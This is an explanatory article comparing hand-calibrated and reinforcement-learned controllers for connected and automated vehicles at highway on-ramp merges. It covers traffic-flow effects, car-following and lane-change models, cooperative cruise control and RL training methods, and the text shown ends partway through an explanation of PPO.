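# Learned and Hand-Calibrated Driving Policies for Connected and Automated Vehicles: Safety, Efficiency and Validation

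## Connected vehicles, highway merging and the two kinds of controller

A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges data by radio with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. Software called the controller decides when the vehicle accelerates, brakes or changes lane. Engineers usually either write the controller's rules and set the few numbers in them by hand, or let a computer learn a driving policy by trial and error in simulated traffic. Highway on-ramps are a common test for both kinds of controller, because a car on a ramp has to find a gap, match the speed of traffic on the main road and deal with other drivers before its lane ends. The practical questions are which kind causes fewer collisions, which lets a road carry more traffic, and how well simulator results hold on real roads.

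### What the radio adds

A vehicle can be connected, automated, or both. In a case study of a Chicago freeway, FHWA, the US government's highway agency, simulated regular vehicles, connected vehicles whose human drivers receive messages, and automated vehicles that drive themselves using only their own sensors. A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) has both a radio and automation.

The automated cars in that simulation carry radar with a range of about 90 metres. They must always be able to stop for a stationary vehicle just beyond that range, which limits their speed. At a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, a car doing 108 kilometres per hour needs the whole 90 metres, before any allowance for reaction time. A radio message can come from a car that is beyond radar range or hidden behind a lorry. It can also report what that car is about to do, which no sensor measures.

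Engineers call this radio traffic V2X, for "vehicle-to-everything". The U.S. Department of Transportation, in its national plan *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (August 2024), uses the term for wireless messages between vehicles, and to and from pedestrians, cyclists and roadside equipment. The engineering standards body SAE International, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), describes vehicles that report their state (a position, say), vehicles that announce their intent (a planned path), and vehicles that seek agreement on a joint plan. SAE's example of a joint plan is a coordinated merge. It adds that it is not suggesting automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe.

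FHWA's *Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025) describes a coordinated merge on a closed oval track in Florida. Two cars on the main road detected each other by radio and formed a platoon, a group that drives together behind a leader. A roadside unit sent them a lower target speed for the merging area. A third car, on the ramp, sent the leader a request to join. The leader accepted, the two cars negotiated a path, and the third car followed it onto the main road. The cars drove at 30 to 35 miles per hour, and the third car joined only at the front or rear of the platoon. FHWA's planned future work included opening a gap in the middle of the platoon, which a busy merge usually requires, and testing on public roads.

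A CAV needs another CAV or roadside equipment to negotiate with. For a long time CAVs will drive among human-driven vehicles, which is called mixed traffic, and the share of vehicles that are CAVs is the penetration rate. If CAVs are distributed at random, the chance that the merging car and the car behind its chosen gap are both CAVs is 1% at a penetration rate of 10%, and 25% at a rate of 50%. Roadside equipment can help at lower penetration rates because it needs only one CAV to communicate with, but it must first be installed. The U.S. Department of Transportation hopes to have V2X on 20% of the National Highway System by 2028 and on all of it by 2036, but it describes these goals as aspirational, and they are not mandatory.

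"Penetration rate" can also mean the share of vehicles that transmit their position and speed, whether or not they drive themselves. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mehamlia, Farhi and Bouali, 2026) uses the term this way. A penetration rate of 60% then means that a traffic controller can observe 60% of vehicles, which readers could mistake for the share that drive themselves.

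### One merge, step by step

The ramp leads into an acceleration lane, which runs alongside the main road for a stretch and then ends. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (Tang and Hu, 2025) divides the merge into stages. In the first, the car speeds up along the acceleration lane and looks for a gap. A usable gap leaves enough distance to both the car that will be ahead and the car that will be behind. The distance to the car behind has to be longer when a person is driving it, because people need time to notice and brake.

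If main-road cars arrive at random, the share of gaps longer than a given time falls exponentially with that time and with the flow of traffic. With 1,000 cars an hour in the lane, about one gap in four is longer than 5 seconds, and about one in sixteen is longer than 10 seconds.

Camera recordings show what gaps drivers accept when merging. Klitzke, Gimm and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction and Analysis of Highway On-Ramp Merging Scenarios from Naturalistic Trajectory Data*, analysed 144 merges at an on-ramp near Braunschweig in Germany. Drivers who merged between two cars took gaps of 5 to 15 seconds in total, with a mean of 9.7. Those who pulled in ahead of a single car left less room. In half of these cases the other car reached the same spot within 3 seconds, and in a quarter within 2. Half the drivers had begun to move over before they had used 27% of the acceleration lane, and about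 four in five before the halfway point. About 7% were still moving across after the lane had ended. The true share of late merges is probably a little higher, because the software missed seven merges that began late. The sample is small and comes from one ramp, but it gives a rough picture of what drivers around a CAV expect.

A car that merges early has had less room to accelerate, so it enters more slowly than the surrounding traffic. This disturbs the flow more than a late merge does and raises the risk that someone behind must brake suddenly. A car that merges late enters at nearly full speed, but Tang and Hu point out that a faster car needs a longer gap. A driver who has passed up earlier gaps may also reach the end of the lane with none available and push in anyway.

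Drivers on the main road can also make room, either by slowing down to open a gap or by moving one lane over. Ibork, Won and Das (2026), in *Z-Merge*, sort earlier merging controllers by which of these manoeuvres they automate, and identify a problem with using either alone. Slowing down can back up traffic further upstream, while changing lanes without adjusting speed can lead to abrupt cut-ins.

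### From one braking car to a slower road

If a car merges at 72 kilometres per hour onto a road where everyone else is driving at 108, the car behind it brakes, then the one behind that. This wave of braking moves backwards along the road while the merging car is still accelerating. Once the merging car reaches the speed of the main road, a second wave, in which cars speed up again, starts moving backwards from its new position. The disturbance ends when the second wave catches the first, which may not happen if the road is full.

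Tang and Hu work out what this costs. When $\mu$ is the flow that the main road can normally discharge, they find that merging reduces it to

$$\mu' = \mu\left(1 - q\,\frac{(v_u - v_M)^2}{2\,a\,v_u}\right)$$

where $q$ is the number of cars that join per second, $v_u$ the speed of the main road, $v_M$ the speed at which a car merges and $a$ its acceleration. The fraction has a plain reading: it is the time that the merging car loses, while it gets up to speed, compared with a car that travelled at full speed throughout. Nobody can pass during that time, so the lane loses it too. Take 600 joining cars an hour and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Merging at 72 kilometres per hour costs 0.83 seconds per car, which is 14% of the road's capacity; merging at 90 costs 0.21 seconds, or 3.5%. Halving the speed difference cuts the loss to a quarter. The model leaves out drivers who swerve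 into the next lane to get past, so the figures show the shape of the effect better than its size on any given road.

Human reactions add to the loss. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, followed individual cars in drone video from two busy road sections in Nanjing. After sharp braking or a lane change just ahead, some drivers are slow to accelerate again, and empty road opens up in front of them. Two drivers in the recordings hesitated for about 3.5 and 4.2 seconds beyond a normal reaction time. At the best flow measured at one of the sites, 2,080 vehicles per hour in each lane, a car goes by every 1.7 seconds, so a hesitation of that length can waste the room of two cars. (It wastes less when a slowdown further ahead would have held up the traffic anyway.)

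When a driver brakes, each driver behind reacts a moment late and tends to brake a little harder than the one in front, until somewhere upstream the traffic stops. Traffic engineers call this a stop-and-go wave. According to *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024), these waves move against the traffic at a fairly steady 10 to 20 kilometres per hour. A driver 5 kilometres back may therefore brake for something that happened twenty minutes earlier. Lane changes are one documented trigger, but waves can also form without any trigger. In a well-known Japanese experiment, one formed among 22 cars on a circular track with no ramp or obstacle. Merges therefore make jams more likely but do not cause all of them.

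Once a queue has formed, less traffic leaves it than the same road carried just before. This lasting loss, called the capacity drop, comes exactly when demand is highest. In the studies that Han and colleagues review, the loss ranges from 3% to 18% between sites, and from 5% to 18% at different times at a single merge. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (Anupriya, Graham and colleagues, 2021) cites values from 2% to 25% from the literature, but its list also includes a San Diego on-ramp where the measured change was about zero. Some economists doubt that heavy demand reduces flow at all. Anupriya and colleagues attribute this doubt to an assumption of steady traffic, which rarely holds on congested roads, though they accept that engineers' usual curve-fitting can also bias the estimates. The drop seems well enough documented at many merges, but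 its size depends on the site. Simulated drivers who never hesitate will produce too small a drop, which will make a controller that prevents jams look less useful than it is.

### Where safety and efficiency conflict

When cars follow one another closely, a lane carries more of them per hour, but each has less time to react. This conflict is sharper at a merge, because a full road leaves few of the gaps that cars need to join safely. *Ramp Metering to Maximize Freeway Throughput under Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2022) compares two policies for the traffic lights that release cars from a ramp. Under both, the road downstream of the merge lost capacity mainly because slow-merging cars required large safe distances, and queues contributed little.

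Larger gaps are not always safer. To absorb a stop-and-go wave, a car has to drop back early and let the wave die out in the gap ahead, which can take as much as 320 metres. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) note in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that when drivers in earlier field experiments left large gaps, others cut in and impatient drivers behind followed too closely.

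In other respects, making merges safer also improves traffic flow. A crash closes a lane, and hard braking is dangerous and also makes drivers hesitate and leave road space unused. A car that enters at the speed of the main road is less likely to be hit from behind and barely reduces the flow. In the ramp-signal study, the capacity loss under the better policy disappeared once ramp cars merged at full speed and traffic ran freely. A controller that smooths out merges can therefore improve both safety and flow, but when the road is dense and the acceleration lane is running out, it has to give up some of one for the other.

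### Written rules and trained policies

In a hand-calibrated controller, people write the rule or equation and set or fit its few parameters. The simulated automated cars in FHWA's case study use such a controller to follow the car ahead. Three constants determine how strongly a car responds to the acceleration of the car ahead, the difference in speed and an error in the gap, with suggested values of 1, 0.58 and 0.1 respectively. An engineer can predict that doubling the last constant will make the car correct its gap twice as strongly. A merging rule can be just as short, such as "join as soon as an acceptable gap appears", one of the two benchmarks Tang and Hu use to test their own method.

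A learned policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function that maps what the car observes to an action. Its internal numbers come from training rather than being set individually by hand. The training is most often reinforcement learning (RL), in which the computer tries actions in a simulator and adjusts the network towards those that earn a higher numerical reward.

Learned controllers still need calibration by hand, but people calibrate the reward rather than the driving itself. In Z-Merge, a learned merging controller, Ibork and colleagues reward or penalise traffic efficiency, safety, comfort, queue length, getting stuck at the end of the acceleration lane, and changing lanes. They also chose the thresholds. For example, a penalty applies when a car is within 1.2 seconds of hitting the one ahead at current speeds. They limited the policy to desired gaps between 5 and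 20 metres. Before weighting, a collision and a lane change both score −1, so only the weights, which the researchers chose empirically, can make a crash worse than a lane change. Mehamlia and colleagues did something similar for a learned ramp signal, with a weight of 1.5 on speed at the merge and 20 on a ramp queue that is about to spill back into the streets.

Some designs fall between the two kinds. Das and Won, in 2021 work described by Ibork and colleagues, kept an ordinary adaptive cruise control, which holds a set gap to the car ahead, and used RL only to adjust the gap. Tang and Hu set penalties for delay and crash risk, and a computer worked backwards from the end of the manoeuvre to calculate where and how fast the car should merge, so the merging rule was neither written by hand nor learned by trial and error.

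The two kinds of controller therefore differ in degree, but the difference affects how reviewers can judge safety. They can often work out on paper how a rule with three constants will make the car respond when the car ahead brakes hard. For a trained network, they mostly have to run it and watch, so they learn for certain only about the situations that came up in the test.

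## How hand-calibrated controllers work and how they are tuned

Simulated cars usually follow the car ahead using one of a few short equations. *Exploring the Impact of Car-Following Models and Controller Formulations* (Raju, 2025) lists those commonly used for automated cars, including the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), adaptive cruise control and its radio-assisted version. A separate rule determines when a car changes lanes, and many simulations use MOBIL ("minimising overall braking induced by lane changes"). IDM and MOBIL were both first designed to imitate human drivers, but engineers also use them to control CAVs.

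### The Intelligent Driver Model

IDM calculates a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing that gap. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set it out as

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

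Six numbers in it are open to choice:

- $v_0$, the desired speed on an empty road (120 kilometres per hour in their simulations)
- $T$, the time headway, meaning the time the car takes to cover the distance to the car ahead (1.6 seconds)
- $s_0$, the gap at a standstill (about 2 metres)
- $a$, the maximum acceleration (0.73 metres per second squared)
- $b$, a comfortable rate of braking (1.67 metres per second squared)
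- $\delta$, which determines how late the car eases off as it nears its desired speed (4)

The first two terms of the acceleration describe driving on an empty road. With $\delta = 4$, a car at half its desired speed still accelerates at 94% of $a$. The last term brakes the car according to how the real gap compares with a target gap $s^*$. This target is the sum of the standstill gap, the distance covered in $T$ seconds and an extra allowance when the car is closing in. The term has little effect if the real gap is several times the target, but it contributes braking of $4a$ if the real gap is half the target.

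The allowance for closing speed makes the car brake early. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary vehicle 300 metres away needs to brake at 1.04 metres per second squared to stop in time. IDM brakes at roughly 0.65, because the required rate is still below the comfortable deceleration $b$. If the driver notices the obstacle only at 150 metres, the car needs to brake at 2.08. IDM then brakes at about 2.6, harder than necessary, until the required rate falls back to near $b$. Treiber and colleagues say this behaviour prevents collisions in the model. Their argument applies to a car that reacts instantly to a vehicle in its own lane.

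### Changing lanes with MOBIL

MOBIL uses a following rule such as IDM to estimate how a lane change would alter the accelerations of three cars: the one changing lanes ($c$), its new follower ($n$) and its old follower ($o$). With a tilde for the acceleration after the change, the car moves over if

$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}} \quad\text{and}\quad (\tilde a_c - a_c) + p\left[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\right] > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

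The left-hand condition is a safety limit on how hard the new follower must brake, set at 4 metres per second squared in *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers* (2022). The right-hand condition weighs the car's own gain against the effect on its neighbours, and the threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ prevents lane changes for a trivial advantage. The weight $p$ is called politeness. According to *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020), a positive value makes the car considerate, zero makes it selfish and a negative value makes it aggressive.

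Suppose a ramp car must brake at 2 metres per second squared because its lane is ending, but could accelerate at 0.5 on the main road. Its gain from merging is 2.5. The car behind the gap is cruising and would have to brake at 3, which is within the safety limit. If politeness, which is set by hand, is 0.5, the sum is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, and the ramp car merges. If politeness is 1, the sum is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the car stays on the ramp, still braking.

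MOBIL needs no separate safety check for the car that changes lanes. *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010) points out that if the gap ahead is too small, the car-following rule predicts hard braking and the incentive to change lanes disappears. But MOBIL considers only immediate neighbours. *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) adds an incentive based on the speed a connected car could gain further down the road.

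### What a shorter headway gains and costs

When traffic flows steadily, nobody accelerates and nobody closes in on the car ahead. Setting both to zero in IDM gives the equilibrium gap:

$$s_e = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1 - (v/v_0)^4}}$$

In this example, cars 5 metres long travel at 25 metres per second, with a desired speed of 33.3 metres per second and a standstill gap of 2 metres. With a headway of 1.2 seconds, the numerator is 32 metres and the gap is 38.7 metres. Each car therefore occupies 43.7 metres of lane, and about 2,060 cars pass per hour. Halving the headway to 0.6 seconds raises the flow to about 3,520 cars per hour.

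| Headway $T$ | Gap | Cars per hour per lane | Longest safe reaction delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 s | 50.8 m | 1,610 | 2.03 s |
| 1.2 s | 38.7 m | 2,060 | 1.55 s |
| 0.6 s | 20.6 m | 3,520 | 0.82 s |

The last column shows the drawback of short headways. If the car ahead brakes to a stop and the follower brakes just as hard but later, the follower travels 25 metres further for every second of delay, and it hits the car ahead if that extra distance exceeds the gap. Raju cites road tests in which the controllers of automated cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond. With a delay of 1.7 seconds and both cars braking at 6 metres per second squared, a follower at the 0.6-second setting hits the car ahead at a relative speed of about 37 kilometres per hour. At the 1.2-second setting, it hits at about 24 kilometres per hour. A separate emergency brake might react sooner, but it would have little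 time to act at a headway of 0.6 seconds.

The capacity gain also shrinks quickly in mixed traffic. If a CAV can keep the short gap only behind another CAV, a quarter of the gaps are short at a penetration rate of 50%. The flow then rises from 2,060 to about 2,300, a gain of 12%, compared with 71% if every car were a CAV.

### Cooperative cruise control and string stability

Adaptive cruise control corrects errors in the gap and in the speed. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds the acceleration of the car ahead, which arrives by radio:

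$$\frac{dv}{dt} = k_a\,a_{\text{ahead}} + k_g\,(s - s_0 - vT) - k_v\,\Delta v$$

The three-constant controller in FHWA's Chicago study has this form, with $k_a = 1$, $k_g = 0.1$ and $k_v = 0.58$. Removing the first term gives the ordinary cruise control that Raju describes.

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car. Suppose the speed of the car ahead swings gently up and down with frequency $\omega$. Under ordinary cruise control, the follower's swing is $|G|$ times as large, where

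$$|G|^2 = \frac{k_g^2 + k_v^2\omega^2}{(k_g - \omega^2)^2 + (k_v + k_gT)^2\omega^2}$$

This ratio stays at or below 1 for every frequency only if $k_gT^2 + 2k_vT \ge 2$. With FHWA's constants, that requires a headway of at least 1.52 seconds. With the radio term, the numerator becomes $(k_g - \omega^2)^2 + k_v^2\omega^2$, which is smaller than the denominator at any positive headway. In this idealised calculation, the radio makes short gaps compatible with smooth traffic. A real car needs a longer headway than the formula gives because of delays in its engine, brakes and radio messages.

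Ordinary cruise control can fail this test on the road. Raju cites an experiment by Gunter and colleagues in which the first of seven cars varied its speed by 6 miles per hour. By the last car the variation had grown to 25 miles per hour, an increase of about 27% from each car to the next, and the automated system switched off.

IDM can amplify disturbances too. Treiber and colleagues found that traffic becomes less stable with a shorter headway, a lower maximum acceleration or a higher comfortable braking rate. With their standard values, jams form at medium densities and travel backwards at about 15 kilometres per hour, much as they do on real motorways. This is useful for simulating human traffic, but using the same values in CAVs may reproduce the jams.

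### Deciding who merges first

Car-following and lane-changing rules do not determine which of two cars should reach the merging point first. The simplest cooperative rule is first in, first out, where cars cross in the order they entered a control zone upstream. This rule needs almost no computation, and every car can work out its place in the order.

To carry out the merging order, controllers often use a virtual platoon. They project each ramp car onto the main road at the same distance from the merging point, so cars on both roads form a single imaginary line. Each CAV then follows the car ahead of it in that line. If a ramp car is 90 metres from the merging point and a main-road car is 100 metres away, the main-road car treats the ramp car as a leader 10 metres ahead and drops back to open a gap before the lanes meet.

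A fixed order can waste capacity. In the simulations in *Stochastic Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Le, Chalaki and colleagues, 2023), cars from different roads must cross at least 2.5 seconds apart, while cars on the same road need a 1.5-second gap. If those gaps were the only limit, strict alternation between roads would let 1,440 cars an hour through. Sending cars in groups of three from the same road would raise that to about 1,960, although some cars would have to wait for others that arrived later. Human drivers complicate matters further because they are not bound to keep a place in the queue.

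### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) replaces a fixed response with a small optimisation problem. The controller predicts the next few seconds, finds the sequence of accelerations $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ with the lowest cost, applies only the first and then solves the problem again with fresh measurements. A simple version for car-following is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left[w_v(v_k - v_0)^2 + w_u u_k^2\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_k \ge s_0 + v_kT, \quad u_{\min} \le u_k \le u_{\max}$$

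People still calibrate this controller by hand, choosing the weights on speed and smoothness, the safe gap, how far ahead to look and how to predict other drivers. They can set a minimum gap as a constraint instead of relying on the constants to produce one, but the constraint protects the car only to the extent that the predictions are right.

Le and colleagues use a method closely related to MPC for merging. A roadside coordinator observes every car and estimates how each human driver follows the car ahead. Each CAV plans a path through the merge when it enters the control zone, leaving a margin for uncertainty about the human drivers. It replans only if a driver's behaviour falls outside the 80% range of the last prediction. In their simulations without replanning, some CAVs violated the safety gaps because drivers did not move as expected. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, average travel time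 fell from 29.1 seconds with no CAVs to 25.0 with 40% CAVs and 21.7 with only CAVs, so a 40% penetration rate gave more than half of the benefit.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative control method for freeway ramp merging in mixed traffic environments*, compared their optimisation method with a simpler PID controller. The optimisation method searches the available gaps, evaluates whether the car ahead of the gap should speed up, the car behind should slow down, both, or neither, and then calculates a smooth path. The PID controller adjusts speed according to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

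With 20% CAVs, equal flows on both roads and 1,400 vehicles an hour, PID control raised the average speed from 20.5 to 23.3 metres per second. At 2,200 vehicles an hour, it lowered the average speed from 19.3 to 18.8, although total travel time was still slightly lower than with no control. The optimiser reached 22.6 at the same flow. A rule that helps in light traffic can evidently lose its benefit in heavy traffic, but each run lasted only three minutes, which is too short to show much about long queues.

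### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers who need realistic human traffic calibrate a model by fitting its parameters so that simulated cars move like recorded ones. Engineers who design a CAV may instead tune the same parameters towards a goal, such as higher speed or fewer near-misses, and they also call this calibration.

IDM is convenient to fit because researchers can estimate the desired speed from light traffic, the headway from dense traffic, and the standstill gap from jams. The acceleration and braking parameters do not affect steady flow, so researchers can adjust them separately to match how stable the traffic is. Treiber and colleagues reproduced the main patterns of congestion on several German motorways by varying only the headway.

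Individual drivers are harder to match. Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, compared IDM using standard values, one set of values fitted in advance, and values estimated for each driver. The third method simulates many candidate values one step ahead and keeps those that best match what the driver did. On congested recordings from US Highway 101, the typical error in a car's position after five seconds was 27.8 metres with standard values, 7.3 with values fitted in advance and 5.9 with individual estimates.

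On faster German motorways, the values fitted in advance gave an error of 35.1 metres, compared with 18.3 for the standard values. The fitted values included a desired speed of only 64 kilometres per hour, which suits a congested road. Individual estimates reduced the error to 8.0 metres, but assuming that every car kept its speed gave an error of only 2.4. A good fit on one road is therefore weak evidence that the values will suit another. Fitted values can also depend on the manoeuvre. In *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers*, the fitted time gap was four times as long for cars returning to their lane after overtaking as for cars pulling out.

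Ivanchev, Eckhoff and Knoll (2019), in *System-Level Optimization of Longitudinal Acceleration of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, tuned controllers for speed, energy efficiency, comfort and safety together. They simulated 50 cars in a single lane, alternating between human-driven and automated. The cars started from rest, and after a minute the leader braked at rates from 2 to 10 metres per second squared. The researchers measured danger as the total time that cars spent less than 3 seconds from a collision at their current speeds.

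A search algorithm looked for settings that no other setting beat on all four goals. The researchers then picked a balanced setting for each controller, weighting speed and safety 3, efficiency 2 and comfort 1. The table shows the change from traffic with only human drivers. "Enhanced IDM" is a version of IDM that reacts less sharply when a gap suddenly shrinks.

| Controller | Speed | Energy efficiency | Comfort | Safety |
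|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced IDM, default | +0.4% | +1.8% | +44.3% | +93.8% |
| Enhanced IDM, balanced | −2.5% | +7.0% | +50.8% | +100% |
| Cruise control, default | +3.2% | +0.6% | +21.6% | +59.9% |
| Cruise control, balanced | −0.2% | +2.4% | +36.1% | +95.5% |

A safety gain of 100% means that no car came within 3 seconds of a collision. Tuning the cruise control lowered speed by 3.4 percentage points and cut the time in danger from 40% of the human level to under 5%. A learned policy that beats the default setting might therefore not beat the tuned one. The study did not include merging and assumed perfect sensors, and Ivanchev and colleagues concede that their simulated humans accelerated and braked too erratically.

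Making driving safer does not always make it slower. Sadid, Qurashi and Antoniou (2022), in *Simulation-based Optimization of Autonomous Driving Behaviors*, also tuned car-following settings in simulated mixed traffic. When they gave safety a higher weight, both safety and efficiency improved. Untuned settings can be both unsafe and inefficient, and a trade-off appears only once tuning can no longer easily improve both.

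### Where the rules break at a merge

Plain IDM responds only to the car ahead in its own lane, so a ramp car and a main-road car, each with a clear road ahead, can approach the same spot side by side and collide. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested IDM on 15 recorded merging scenes involving 87 vehicles. On their collision measure, plain IDM scored 7.66 and a version fitted in advance scored 1.28.

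They also tried a cooperative version, which compares the times at which two cars will reach the merging point and can make the main-road car follow a projection of the ramp car. A parameter between 0 and 1 controls how readily the main-road car yields. At 1 there were no collisions, but the cars were so cautious that speeds fell towards zero. When the researchers estimated the parameters from recorded drivers, there were again no collisions, and speeds stayed close to the recorded ones.

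IDM can also brake too hard once it responds to a merging car. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second with a headway setting of 1.2 seconds, and another car enters 15 metres ahead, moving 5 metres per second slower. If the new car holds its speed, braking at 0.83 metres per second squared is enough to avoid it. With the acceleration and braking values of Treiber and colleagues, IDM gives a braking rate of about 25 metres per second squared, far more than tyres can deliver. Enhanced IDM softens this response by also calculating the braking needed if the car ahead keeps its current acceleration.

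*Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, 2020) compares two hand-written strategies for handling a car that cuts in. A reactive car responds only when the centre of the merging car crosses the lane boundary, while a predictive car responds when the manoeuvre begins and may slow down for a ramp car even before that. The simulated road had two lanes and a 300-metre acceleration lane, with 250 or 750 ramp cars an hour. The simulated human drivers could abandon a lane change halfway, which many simulators do not allow.

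As the share of reactive cars grew, drivers merged later and abandoned more attempts. To check whether differences in car-following were responsible, the researchers repeated the comparison with IDM controlling every car. They counted a conflict when two cars passed the same point less than half a second apart. At the higher ramp flow, reactive control produced an average of 411.3 conflicts and 149 abandoned lane changes, while predictive control produced 6.3 conflicts and no abandoned lane changes.

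The predictive car slows down to make room, which could reduce throughput, but Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues did not measure this. At the lower ramp flow, predictive cars even raised the speed at which others changed lanes. The results are therefore better evidence that two hand-written controllers can differ enormously in safety than that the safer one slows traffic. The predictive design's advantage was also limited, because with heavy ramp traffic and 50% automated cars, the main road sometimes slowed to below 18 kilometres per hour, where the predictive rule switches off. Lane-changing speeds were then similar for both designs.

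The conflict counts rank the two designs but do not predict crash rates. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) explain in *Agents for Traffic Simulation* that standard traffic models assume rational drivers who avoid collisions. Crashes can still occur in such simulations because the equations are unstable or a car physically cannot stop in time, but they are not a reliable measure of how often people crash.

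## How driving policies are learned

Hand-written rules fail at a merge mainly in situations for which their designers wrote no response. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy learns its responses in simulation instead of having engineers write them. Engineers build a simulated merge, decide what the car can observe and do, and write a formula that scores the result.

### The training loop

Nakka, Chalaki and Malikopoulos (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Coordination Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained cars to merge from a single-lane ramp onto a single-lane main road. Each car observes six numbers: its own position and speed, and those of the nearest car ahead on each of the two roads. A small neural network turns them into an acceleration between −3 and 3 metres per second squared. The simulator applies it for a tenth of a second, moves every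 car, and returns six new numbers and a reward:

$$r = r_{\text{speed}} + 20\,r_{\text{rear}} + 20\,r_{\text{lateral}}$$

The speed term reaches 1 at the limit of 15 metres per second. The other two are zero until the car comes within half a metre of another, either on its own road or where the roads join. They then equal −1 divided by the distance, so a gap of 0.4 metres subtracts 50 points. An episode lasts up to 50 seconds and ends early if cars collide. Each car earns a bonus if they all get through. Training took 15,000 episodes, or at most about nine days of simulated driving.

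This reward does not include a safe following distance, so a car travelling at full speed two metres behind another receives the maximum reward for that step. The policy can learn to keep a safe distance only because tailgating tends to lead to a penalty some steps later, which the algorithm has to attribute to the earlier action that caused it.

Other designs give the car more information. In *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026), a car observes up to four of its nearest neighbours within 150 metres, with zeros in place of any missing neighbours. Ibork and colleagues add traffic information from a roadside unit for each zone of the merge. In *PPO-Based Vehicle Control for Ramp Merging Scheme Assisted by Enhanced C-V2X* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), each car broadcasts its identity, position, speed, heading, road and the time of the message. The receiver multiplies the speed by the message's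 age to estimate how far the sender has moved since. Without this correction, the position of a car travelling at 20 metres per second would be off by 2 metres when the message is a tenth of a second old.

In *Highway Merging Control Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Irshayyid (2024) reviews earlier designs and notes that more information also makes training harder. These designs observe anywhere from one neighbour to every car in range.

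The policies also differ in the actions they can choose. Teng and colleagues' cars choose among five manoeuvres: change lane left, change lane right, accelerate, slow down or hold speed. Wu and colleagues' ramp cars use ordinary cooperative cruise control until they reach the merging area, where a trained policy takes over acceleration and steering. Ibork and colleagues combine a choice of manoeuvre with a continuous choice of desired gap.

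### Learning what each manoeuvre is worth

Value-based methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected total future reward if a car takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and chooses well afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates it with a neural network. The car calculates the value of each manoeuvre and performs the one with the highest value.

Training compares each estimate with what happened next. If the car earns reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$, the algorithm calculates a target $y$ and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error:

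$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{loss} = \big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2$$

Suppose the network estimates the value of a lane change at 8. The car changes lanes, receives a reward of 0.5 and reaches a situation whose best action has an estimated value of 9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is 8.6, so the estimate rises a little. Over many such updates, a crash lowers the estimated value of the action just before it, then of the action before that.

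The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With steps of a tenth of a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 90% of its value if $\gamma$ is 0.999, but almost none if it is 0.9. A merge takes several seconds, so the choice of $\gamma$ can matter as much as any weight in the reward.

The car must sometimes try actions that look inferior, or the algorithm cannot learn whether they are better. The algorithm also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. Because the target depends on the network's own estimates, errors in those estimates can compound, so algorithms usually calculate the target with a second copy of the network that changes slowly. In Nakka and colleagues' version, the copy's weights move 1% of the way towards the original's at each update.

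DQN suits a choice among five manoeuvres, but not a choice of acceleration, which can take any value within a range. Nakka and colleagues therefore train a second network, the actor, to output the acceleration with the highest value as estimated by the value network, or critic.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods start from a policy that gives each action a probability, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the network. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Irshayyid writes this surplus, called the advantage, as

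$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $V$ is a critic's estimate of the future reward from a situation. Suppose a ramp car in a situation worth 5 brakes, earns 0.2 and reaches a situation worth 6. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the advantage is 1.14, so the algorithm makes braking more likely there. The change in $\theta$ follows the average of $A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over many such steps.

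A large update based on a few lucky merges can ruin a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits this risk. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one, $\rho = \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

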